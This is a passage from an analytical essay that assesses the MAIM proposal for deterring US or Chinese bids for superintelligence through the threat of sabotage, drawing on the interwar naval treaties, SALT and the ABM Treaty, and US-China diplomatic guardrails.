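These difficulties can lead to mistakes in both directions. A government might miss a real bid, or it might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and take that for a bid. Suppose that a country has 20 large AI projects and one of them is a bid. Its rival's spies correctly flag a bid 90 percent of the time and wrongly flag an ordinary project only 5 percent of the time. On average they raise 0.9 correct alarms and 0.95 false ones, so even these very good spies are wrong slightly more often than they are right. (The figures are invented.)

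Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology, and that frontier datacentres are too big and too hot to hide easily. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the danger would go away if nobody talked about MAIM. But MAIM is supposed to stop bids for superintelligence while sparing commercial AI, which requires a government to know much more about a datacentre than its location.

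A state threatening sabotage also needs to know quickly when a rival has crossed the line. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, argues that waiting for a recursion means waiting until the last possible moment. If China needed two months to detect one, another month to convince its leaders and two more to carry out an attack, a laboratory working at ten times its former speed would have done more than four years' worth of research by then.

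Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take longer than Abecassis fears, and they think military hackers would prepare their attacks well in advance. Preparation would save time on the attack itself, but leaders would still have to decide whether to launch it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants had to recommend an American response to the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Those who thought it would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. A government can therefore respond faster, but partly by cutting out the people who might have noticed a false alarm.

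### Would it dare to attack?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticised MAIM within a week of the release of the paper that proposed it. In Mazarr's later summary, they argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. They also argued that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to block the attack.

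Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI is easy to disrupt because it depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in a few conspicuous places, and on supply chains so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. They and their critics seem to have different targets in mind. Disrupting one project might mean attacking a handful of sites, while crippling a whole country's AI industry would mean attacking hundreds. MAIM requires only the smaller attack for now, but that could change if developers learn to spread a project over many datacentres.

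Even an easy target may be too dangerous to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the country attacked can threaten to retaliate. The 2018 US nuclear posture review suggested that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, so China would have to consider the risk of nuclear war before disabling an American datacentre. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American policy as evidence that vague threats work. If the policy does deter cyberattacks, it would presumably deter some of those that MAIM depends on.

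Wildeford and Delaney also note that the idea is unfamiliar, since most governments regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a datacentre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and they compare the idea to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence, though the president of the country attacked might not agree.

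An attacker could avoid retaliation by staying anonymous. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who was responsible, because the risk of sabotage makes a bid less attractive. But a victim that doesn't know who attacked it can't know what the attacker wanted it to stop, and might retaliate against the wrong country. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which finding out who was behind a cyberattack was one of the main things participants needed before they could decide on a response.

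Fear could also make a government too willing to attack. Rehman and colleagues predict that each side would study the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In the earlier example, sabotage would do China 10 units of harm and a finished American superintelligence would do it 100. If China had only one chance to act and was sure the attack would work, it should attack any project it thought had more than a 10 percent chance of being a real bid for superintelligence. Among projects just above that threshold, about nine in ten would not be real bids.

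Hendrycks and Khoja want to prevent this with a series of escalating responses that starts with mild ones. This would make each attack less dangerous, but could also make attacks more common. If a mild cyberattack did China only 2 units of harm and had a 50 percent chance of stopping the project, China should launch one even if its suspicion were just over 4 percent.

Arnold worries about a further spiral, in which each side attacks first because it expects the other to do so. The comparison with nuclear weapons is a little misleading here, because a strike on missile silos destroys missiles that would otherwise hit back, while wrecking a datacentre doesn't stop hackers from attacking the saboteur's own projects, unless the hackers are AIs running in that datacentre.

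### What is a delay worth?

Abecassis doubts sabotage could do more than slow a project. Developers watch a training run closely and keep saved copies of the model, so they can restore the last good one. The Stuxnet worm probably damaged only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop games he knows, the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other's AI projects in secret, but both carry on at a slower pace. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development, though he acknowledges the sample is small.

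Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the action succeeds. MAIM is meant to work by denial. Abecassis argues that if sabotage can't reliably stop a rival from building superintelligence, governments would have to threaten harm unrelated to the project, which is much more likely to lead to war.

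Rehman and colleagues object that even a believable threat might not deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. This would be right if sabotage only spoiled a training run. But a state that holds back keeps its datacentres and can use them to sell AI services. A state that tries and loses its datacentres, or has to spend months removing hidden faults from its software, is considerably worse off than if it had held back.

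Hendrycks and Khoja want to delay dangerous projects for some years, until states can set up a system that relies more on verification. They don't claim that sabotage would stop superintelligence for good. They add that a state determined to go ahead would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research.

A delay matters more when the race is close. The best Chinese models are only about three months behind the best public American ones, so an attack that delayed American companies by six months could put China ahead. (The American lead may be longer than three months, because American companies also have unreleased models.) For a country trying to win, falling behind is almost as bad as failing, so the threat of a six-month delay might deter it.

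If China launched the same attack but kept working on its own models, Washington could reasonably conclude that China was trying to win the race, not stop it. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate in response. But he also thinks that a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. So a state that stays within bounds needs to know both that its rival won't attack it and that its rival will stay within bounds too.

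### What does a state gain by holding back?

The earlier model assumed that a state that made no bid would keep all of v, the value to it of the status quo. Now let r be the chance that rivals attack it anyway, and suppose for simplicity that such an attack costs it everything. The state bids when

s(1 − q) > v(1 − r)

where s is still the chance that an undisturbed bid would succeed. With s = 0.5, q = 0.4 and v = 0.45, a bid is worth 0.30. A state that feels safe as long as it complies has 0.45 and holds back. If it sees a 40 percent chance of an attack even though it complies, holding back is worth only 0.27, and it bids. The turning point is a one-in-three chance. (If an attack cost a complying state only half of v, the turning point would be two in three.)

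If a state is equally likely to be sabotaged whether or not it bids for superintelligence, the threat of sabotage doesn't affect its choice. The threat deters a state only to the extent that bidding makes sabotage more likely.

A more aggressive rival can therefore deter less. Suppose that China acts on weaker evidence, which raises q from 0.4 to 0.5 but also raises r from 0.1 to 0.4. The value of an American bid falls from 0.30 to 0.25, but the value of holding back falls further, from about 0.41 to 0.27. The United States still does better by holding back, but only slightly.

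Shared datacentres are likely to keep r high, because a rival may not be able to tell a laboratory's experiments from a bank's customer service, or to stop one without the other. A government that allowed a bid for superintelligence would have to count the bank's losses too, which strengthens the threat. But the bank can't reduce its risk by behaving well, because the risk comes from the laboratory. Its country's economic use of AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to tolerate, would be in danger whenever a rival suspected another project in the same datacentre.

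Hendrycks and Khoja expect that threats aimed specifically at recursion would push even a determined rival towards less risky methods. This requires those methods to be noticeably safer from attack. An American company that accepted slower progress to keep its researchers in charge would want to know that China could distinguish its approach from recursion and cared about the difference.

The same problem is clearest in a simple model of the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow most if the two countries cooperated, but both choose sabotage because a one-off game doesn't reward restraint. In reality, the two countries deal with each other for decades, and each can respond to restraint with restraint. The absence of any known sabotage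 suggests that they don't yet see the race as a one-off game.

Some countries have expanded their nuclear work after compliance failed to protect them from attack or sanctions. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, although Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspectors had been visiting the site. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that the attack led Iraq to start a determined, secret nuclear weapons programme. Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear work in 2015. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and reimposed sanctions, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year.

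Neither case proves that the country would have stayed within the rules if left alone; Iraq, for one, was probably interested in a bomb before 1981. But both governments learned that following the rules wouldn't necessarily keep them safe, and a Chinese or American leader could draw the same lesson.

Promises of restraint can also fail because the other side doesn't recognise them. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the Chinese team mistook the Americans' attempts to signal restraint for preparations for combat. Signals about AI could be even harder to interpret. If an American laboratory moved most of its chips from research to serving customers, an observer in Beijing might see only that its datacentres were as busy as before.

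### What could inspections change?

Inspectors could help by catching more bids and by clearing more innocent projects. Suppose that without them q is 0.4 and r is 0.3. With s and v as before, a bid is worth 0.30 and holding back about 0.32, close enough that the state might choose either. If inspections raised q to 0.6 and cut r to 0.05, a bid would be worth 0.20 and holding back 0.43. More than half of the increase in holding back's advantage comes from protecting states that comply.

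Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of sabotage to make a rival admit inspectors. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state can't make a believable threat about a line it can't monitor, and it can't monitor the line until the rival has admitted inspectors. The only way out he sees is to threaten things unconnected with dangerous AI, which the rival would resist as blackmail.

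A refusal to admit inspectors is easy to observe, so a government could say that it would treat any very large datacentre that refused inspection as suspect, even without knowing what happened inside. This would be unfair to a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets, so the inspections would have to keep those secrets safe. Both countries might also accept inspections without any threat, since each would gain from having its own innocent projects cleared. Hendrycks and Khoja imagine a similar arrangement, in which states start with ordinary spying and gradually replace it with agreed verification. They describe work on the verification technology as early but promising.

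Inspections can also endanger the state being inspected. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it helps an enemy attack. One of their examples is Iraq, where American intelligence used United Nations inspections for its own spying in the 1990s. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, and Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years afterwards.

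An inspector who learned which rooms of a datacentre held the research computers, and how those were powered and cooled, would know a lot that a saboteur could use. This trade-off between inspection and security is slightly easier under MAIM than it was for Iraq, because MAIM already depends on states leaving their AI projects open to attack. A state that planned a bid for superintelligence would lose something by letting inspectors in, but one that planned to comply might reasonably think its rival could sabotage the site anyway.

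Separating frontier research from customer services would help both inspectors and saboteurs. Wildeford and Delaney mention a possible agreement to make AI infrastructure more specialised. If laboratories did their frontier research in particular datacentres and ran customers' services in others, a rival could inspect the research sites closely and promise not to attack the commercial ones. An attack on a research site would then do much less harm to banks and hospitals. Separation would be expensive, because a company that now does research at night on chips its customers leave idle would have to buy a second set. Inspectors would also have to visit the commercial sites occasionally to check that nobody was doing research there.

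The two governments are nowhere near such an arrangement. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither measure includes verification or enforcement. The channel could still help keep a frightened government from assuming sabotage after an unexplained failure, but it can't show either side that the other is staying within the tolerated limits.

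### How likely is it to work?

Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, put numbers on the main steps after reviewing the arguments of both camps:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
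| If both happen, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. For simplicity, he assumes China is the saboteur.

These estimates are one researcher's judgments. Nobody can calculate them from past cases, because no country is known to have sabotaged another's superintelligence project. On the first step, Delaney weighed the possibility that a recursion would turn a small lead into a huge one against the difficulty of neutralising nuclear weapons. He also considered that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Someone who gave slightly more weight to one argument could easily arrive at 60 or 80 percent for that step. Lowering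 all three estimates by ten points would make the result 15 percent, and raising them by ten points would make it 39 percent.

The steps also affect one another. Delaney can multiply his estimates because each assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back. If new American threats of retaliation cut the chance of backing down from 60 to 30 percent, that change alone would halve the total to about 13 percent. If the threats also made China more cautious, and the chance of effective sabotage fell from 60 to 40 percent, the total would be about 8 percent. Events outside the calculation could raise the total. For example, Delaney thinks that attacks on American datacentres would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

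Also, the 25 percent is better understood as the chance that China's sabotage delays American AI and the United States then backs down. The second step already includes a six-month delay, so the figures imply a 42 percent chance of such a delay whether or not the United States backs down.

Both figures leave out the outcome Hendrycks and colleagues most want, in which the United States never starts a bid because it expects sabotage, and China never has to attack. Delaney recognises this possibility but doesn't estimate its probability. He also says such a standoff would last only if each side could verify that the other wasn't secretly trying to build superintelligence.

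## Where did competition go when earlier treaties limited one kind of weapon?

If the threat of sabotage stopped both countries from pursuing superintelligence, they would still have the money, the engineers and the mutual fear that drove the race. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rivalry to move into areas such as chips and drones. When a treaty limits one category of weapon, states often compete harder in a category it leaves open, a pattern known as displacement. This happened after the great powers limited battleships in 1922, and it seemed to happen again after the superpowers limited nuclear missiles in 1972.

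### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships that they could barely afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), with the American, British and Japanese caps in a ratio of 5:5:3. It also stopped nearly all construction of new capital ships for ten years.

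| | Capital ships allowed (tons) | Aircraft carriers allowed (tons) | Heavy cruisers laid down, 1922–36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 18 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 12 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 7 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 7 |

Japan accepted the smaller share partly because the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. Japan also got an American promise not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam.

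The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. Any larger ship, except a carrier, counted against the capital-ship allowance, so navies had a strong reason to build cruisers right up to the 10,000-ton limit. The newest American cruisers in 1922 displaced about 7,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. Within a few years all five navies were building much bigger ones, later called heavy cruisers. Fitting large guns and powerful engines into 10,000 tons left little weight for armour, and the first two French ships were "virtually unprotected", according to the history site Weapons and Warfare.

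By June 1927, Britain and Australia had laid down about a dozen heavy cruisers, Japan ten and the United States two. That month Britain, Japan and the United States met in Geneva to limit them. Britain wanted about 70 cruisers, most of them small, to guard its trade routes. The United States wanted fewer but larger ones, partly because it had agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands and needed ships that could sail far without a base. The conference failed in August, and in 1929 Congress authorised 15 more heavy cruisers.

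The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the United States to 18 heavy cruisers, Britain to 15 and Japan to 12, and it also capped the three navies' light cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Competition then moved to building the largest light cruisers the treaty allowed. Japan's *Mogami* class had fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and the United States responded with ships that had fifteen 6-inch guns. After Japan left the treaties, it replaced the guns on its four *Mogamis* with 8-inch ones, which made them heavy cruisers.

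### Carriers and submarines

The Washington treaty capped carriers, but it also let the United States and Japan each convert into carriers two large warships under construction that they would otherwise have had to scrap. The American ships were *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and the Japanese ships were *Akagi* and *Kaga*, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018). Both Japanese ships took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

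Few negotiators in 1922 foresaw how important aircraft carriers would become. The treaty classed all existing carriers as "experimental" so that navies could replace them at any age. It defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons to keep it outside the limits. The London treaty (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, NavWeaps) brought such small carriers under the limits.

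Britain wanted to abolish submarines in 1922, but France refused, and the Washington treaty set no limit on their total tonnage. The only treaty limit that mattered for submarines was the 8-inch maximum for guns, and France built one, the *Surcouf*, with two guns of that size. In London, the United States, Britain and Japan accepted a limit of 52,700 tons of submarines each. France and Italy did not join that part of the agreement.

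### How much harm did the cruisers do?

Navies had other reasons to build these cruisers, and the treaty probably affected the size of the ships more than the decision to build them. Britain's cruisers were worn out after the war, Japan had already designed its first heavy cruisers, and any navy preparing to fight across the Pacific would have wanted larger ships. But without the treaty, five navies with different needs are unlikely to have all chosen 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns.

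The cruiser race was also much smaller than the race it replaced. At 10,000 tons each, all 59 heavy cruisers would have totaled 590,000 tons, about a third of the capital-ship tonnage the treaty still allowed. The United States alone gave up six battleships it had already begun building, which at 43,200 tons each would have outweighed all 18 of its heavy cruisers.

The limits on capital ships held for about 14 years, and Japanese politics did more to end them than the competition in cruisers did. Japan's naval staff wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, but the London treaty allowed only 60 percent. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had pushed that treaty through. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was ending the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. Less than a year later Japan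 began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, well over the old limit of 35,000.

### Missile defence and multiple warheads

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both began work on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. A good shield would weaken the other side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If the United States could stop 100 missiles, the Soviet Union would want at least 100 more to compensate, and the Americans would then want a bigger shield. In a crisis, a country with a good shield might also be tempted to strike first. Limiting the shields was meant to remove both dangers.

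Some officials in Washington wanted a treaty for a different reason. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, describes how Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard saw missile defence as an American strength because the United States was ahead in computing and electronics. They wanted a system with 12 sites. But in August 1969 the Senate approved its first phase only on the vice-president's casting vote, and Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest any time soon. They then backed strict limits to stop the Soviet Union from building missile defences that Congress would not fund at home. They also made sure that the treaty allowed research and let either side withdraw.

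Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972. It allowed each country two missile-defence sites, which they later reduced to one with 100 launchers. The same day they signed a five-year interim agreement, part of SALT I, that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that neither side could build more silos on land, but both could modernise the missiles inside them. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600.

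The agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. *Nixon and Brezhnev sign historic arms treaty* (1972), a newspaper report from the next day, noted this and said that American missiles with multiple warheads made up for the larger number of Soviet missiles. Each of these warheads could hit a different target. Before multiple warheads were added, the 1,710 American launchers could hit about as many separate targets. By the late 1970s, 550 of the land-based missiles had three warheads each and 496 of the 656 submarine missiles had about ten, so the same number of launchers carried about 7,300 warheads. The Soviet Union later did the same, and by the mid-1980s it had about 1,400 land-based missiles with roughly 6,400 warheads.

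Pentagon estimates from the time, which include bombs carried by aircraft, give these rough totals:

| Year | American strategic warheads | Soviet strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| 1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| 1980 | 9,200 | 6,000 |

### Did the freeze cause the extra warheads?

The dates don't fit very well with the idea that the superpowers put their effort into warheads because they had frozen launchers. The United States first flight-tested missiles with multiple warheads in 1968 and began to deploy them in 1970, two years before the freeze. It developed them partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences and partly because extra warheads were a cheap way to cover more targets. The American warhead total grew by about 850 a year between 1970 and 1972, but by only about 440 a year from 1972 to 1980.

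The Soviet figures better fit the idea that limiting one weapon shifts competition to another. The Soviet total grew by about 350 warheads a year before the agreement and about 440 a year afterwards, and the Soviet Union deployed its first multiple warheads after signing it. But Soviet engineers had been several years behind and would surely have copied the American missiles even without the agreement.

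The competition in warheads had begun before the freeze, which ruled out building more launchers but let that competition continue. The ABM Treaty should have reduced the American need for more warheads, since it would leave hardly any Soviet defences to overwhelm. But the Americans kept adding them because by then the armed forces had other uses for them.

The two governments also had a chance to ban missiles with multiple warheads. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban with inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but not testing. That would have let it catch up in the technology, and the Americans would have had no way to check its factories. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with these missiles would be like.

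### Why warheads were worse than cruisers

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything can destroy only 500 silos, which leaves it with no missiles and its victim with 500. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can target all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800, so striking first gives a huge advantage.

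Multiple warheads therefore brought back the temptation to strike first that the ABM Treaty was meant to reduce. Submarines at sea limited the danger, because neither side could destroy them all. Heavy cruisers did not threaten battleships in the same way, because ten extra cruisers gave a navy some advantage but did not let it sink the enemy's battle fleet in one morning.

Carriers, however, could come close to doing that by 1941. By letting navies convert unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into carriers, the treaty shifted effort from a weapon that was becoming obsolete to the one that would replace it. The cap on carriers limited the damage, but nobody had set it in anticipation of an attack like Pearl Harbor. Negotiators who want to steer a rivalry into safer forms of competition have to judge what the weapons they still allow will be able to do in 20 years.

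In both cases, later treaties eventually limited the new kind of weapon too. The London treaty came eight years after the Washington treaty, and SALT II, which limited the number of missiles with multiple warheads, came seven years after SALT I. The United States never ratified SALT II, though both sides largely kept to it for several years. A further treaty, signed in 1993, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But the United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, as Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records, and Russia abandoned the 1993 treaty the next day.

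### What states could count

Coe and Vaynman explain why the great powers limited large warships between the wars but not aircraft or armies. The Washington treaty needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one "from one source or another".

Spies were worse at judging the size of ships than at counting them. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* docked at Gibraltar in 1936, British engineers reportedly discovered that it was well over the treaty limit of 10,000 tons. Japan later hid the *Yamato* behind screens, and American intelligence underestimated the size of its guns. But small violations made little difference to the balance between fleets, and the treaties limiting Japan's navy had expired by the time it built the *Yamato*.

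Aircraft were much harder to limit. A factory that made airliners could switch to making bombers, and the United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. Inspectors might have been able to tell the difference, as they had in Germany after the First World War. But Britain did not want inspectors to find out how few weapons it had in stock, because France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

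In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement without inspectors survives if a state that is tempted to arm in secret has more to lose than to gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or war, G is how much better off a cheating state is with the weapon than if it is caught without it, and k is the cost of trying. As before, δ is the weight states give to the next period.

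Take δ = 0.9, S = 2, G = 5 and k = 0.05, and suppose that spies have only a 10 percent chance of detecting the effort. For a slow weapon such as a battleship, with λ = 0.05, the left side is 0.26 and the right side 0.18, so the agreement holds. For a weapon that a state can build more quickly, with λ = 0.2, the left side is 0.50 and the right side 0.85, so the state cheats. Inspectors who raised the chance of detection to 50 percent would bring the left side up to 1.08 and rescue the agreement. (The numbers are invented, and they ignore anything else that the inspectors might learn.)

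Concern about what else inspectors might learn often prevents an agreement, and Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off between inspection and security throughout the Cold War. SALT I became possible largely because satellites could count silos without anyone visiting them. Satellites could not show how many warheads were inside each missile, which is one reason the agreement limited launchers. They also helped protect the ABM Treaty. In 1983 they detected a large Soviet radar in a part of Siberia where the treaty did not allow one, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and took the radar down.

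When negotiators could not avoid inspections, they looked for ways to reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not tolerate Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty relied on more limited visits. At one Soviet factory that made both banned and permitted missiles, the Americans planned to use a sensor that could identify any banned missile leaving the factory but would not reveal the design of the permitted ones.

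### Is AI more like a battleship or an aircraft factory?

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. A technology falls into this zone when its military and civilian uses look alike and it is used throughout both the military and the economy. Inspecting an AI model closely enough to verify a limit could reveal both military and commercial secrets, whereas an inspector who visits a nuclear power station learns very little about the rest of a country's military or economy.

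Vaynman and Volpe count aircraft among the technologies whose military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart, which seems to contradict the interwar evidence. The likely explanation is that aircraft changed. Military and civilian planes often differed little in 1921, but a modern fighter looks nothing like an airliner. Vaynman and Volpe describe a similar change in rockets. In the early 1960s the superpowers launched satellites and nuclear missiles from similar sites. The two became easy to distinguish once the armed forces moved their missiles into hardened silos, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground.

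They suggest that governments and companies could do this deliberately with AI, for example by requiring military systems to carry a digital watermark or run on separate hardware. This might work for drones and missiles, but it would be much less useful for identifying an attempt to build superintelligence, because the most dangerous research could take place in a company with no military customers. They also warn that states will not accept such rules if secret cheating could bring a large and lasting advantage, and Hendrycks and colleagues think a superintelligence would bring one.

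### Where would blocked AI competition go?

After the 1922 treaty, states competed by building the largest ships it still allowed. After 1930 they turned to the largest light cruisers. In the 1970s the superpowers competed over what went inside the missile silos whose number they had just frozen. A state that can't have the weapon it wants usually looks for the closest substitute, and the substitute's safety for others is a secondary concern at best.

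If a company were barred from starting an intelligence recursion, in which AI research is fully automated, its closest substitute would be to automate nearly all of that research and keep just enough people involved to comply, rather than to build drones. Navies similarly built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton treaty limit. Some money would still go into chips and robots, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope, because these are useful anyway. But much of the competition would probably be in research just within the limit, where it would be hardest to monitor.

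Building cruisers also did not bring a country closer to a larger battle fleet. Cruisers could not be combined into a battleship, and sailing one did not help its owner design the next. Even the *Mogami*s, which Japan could upgrade to heavy cruisers, needed months in a dockyard. Competition that shifts into ordinary AI, by contrast, could bring a country closer to superintelligence, because a permitted AI model can help to build its successor and a company can move the chips that run the model from customers to research overnight.

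Hendrycks and colleagues, using the ABM Treaty as a model, suggest formal understandings that neither side will fortify its datacentres, so that both remain open to sabotage. Each side would have a good chance of verifying this, because a huge underground datacentre, like an ABM site, would take years to build and satellites could probably see the work. But a developer that could not bury its datacentre might spread the project over 20 ordinary ones, or keep copies of the model in allied countries. Either would protect the project from sabotage without breaking the agreement, much as extra warheads got around the freeze on launchers.

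The signatories of the Washington treaty expected some of these problems and agreed to hold a conference after eight years to consider changes that new technology might require. Eight years was reasonable for warships but is far too long for AI. In late 2019, seven years ago, OpenAI's newest language model was GPT-2, which struggled to keep a story coherent for a page. An agreement on AI would need a review every few months, and inspectors would need the authority to restrict a new category of system before companies had built systems of that kind.

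## Have the United States and China been able to put limits on their competition?

The United States and China have no treaty on AI. But since 2021 they have tried to keep their wider rivalry from turning into war, and their presidents have discussed AI at several summits. Countries that can't keep a military hotline open are unlikely to let inspectors into each other's datacentres, so this record is a fair guide to what they might agree on about superintelligence.

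### From coexistence to guardrails

Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan, who had both worked for Barack Obama, set out the basic idea in *Competition Without Catastrophe*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2019. They argued that the United States should treat the rivalry as a lasting condition to manage, and try to coexist with China on terms that favoured American interests. They thought the United States had been wrong to hope that trade and diplomacy would make China more liberal, and would be just as wrong to expect China to collapse under pressure, as the Soviet Union had.

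Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, proposed a plan he called managed strategic competition. In *Short of War* (2021) and *The Avoidable War* (2022), he suggested that each government tell the other in detail which acts would risk a war, especially over Taiwan. Both would accept limits on what their armed forces and hackers did. For example, the United States might stop sending senior officials to Taipei, and China might hold fewer exercises near the island. They would compete openly in areas those limits didn't cover, and cooperate where their interests overlapped, as on climate change and nuclear arms control. Rudd compared this to the arrangements the superpowers made after the Cuban missile crisis, and hoped that Washington and Beijing could reach similar ones without first going through a crisis.

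Like the plan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed later, Rudd's plan tries to make a rivalry safer by moving it away from the most dangerous acts. But Rudd included technology among the areas where the two countries should compete, and he made no exception for superintelligence. Under his plan, a country could try to build superintelligence without breaking any rule, unless its rival had already named that as a red line.

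Sullivan and Campbell both joined the Biden administration. In November 2021, Biden told Xi Jinping in a video meeting that their countries needed "common-sense guardrails" to keep competition from becoming conflict. These guardrails were mostly channels for communication, such as calls between military commanders and regular meetings of officials. They could prevent misunderstandings but hardly limited the competition itself. In October 2022, the administration imposed sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips.

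### Why Beijing objected

Chinese officials disliked both the guardrails and the word "competition". In March 2023 Qin Gang, then foreign minister, said the American idea of guardrails really meant China should not respond, in words or actions, when the United States attacked it. He compared the relationship to a race in which one athlete keeps trying to trip the other.

Qin had a point, because a hotline did nothing about the chip controls or American arms sales to Taiwan, while American officials wanted to discuss China's likely reactions, such as military exercises around the island. If talking makes those reactions less dangerous, it also makes it safer for Washington to provoke them. But an accidental war would be as disastrous for China as for the United States, and Qin's complaint applies less to Rudd's plan, which asked for American concessions too.

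A limit on attempts to build superintelligence would be harder to dismiss as a way of holding China back, because the United States has better chips and slightly better models and would probably have to give up more. Chinese leaders might still suspect a trick. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted to talk about AI only because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

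### Channels that close when they are needed

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by cancelling talks between military commanders, talks between defence officials, and meetings on safety at sea. The following February, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military channels only in November 2023, 15 months after China cut them. In July 2024 China also suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan.

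So Beijing treats these channels partly as a favour that it can withdraw. This seriously weakens the case for relying on a hotline to keep an AI incident from escalating, because an incident would be most dangerous during a crisis over Taiwan, when China would be most likely to stop answering.

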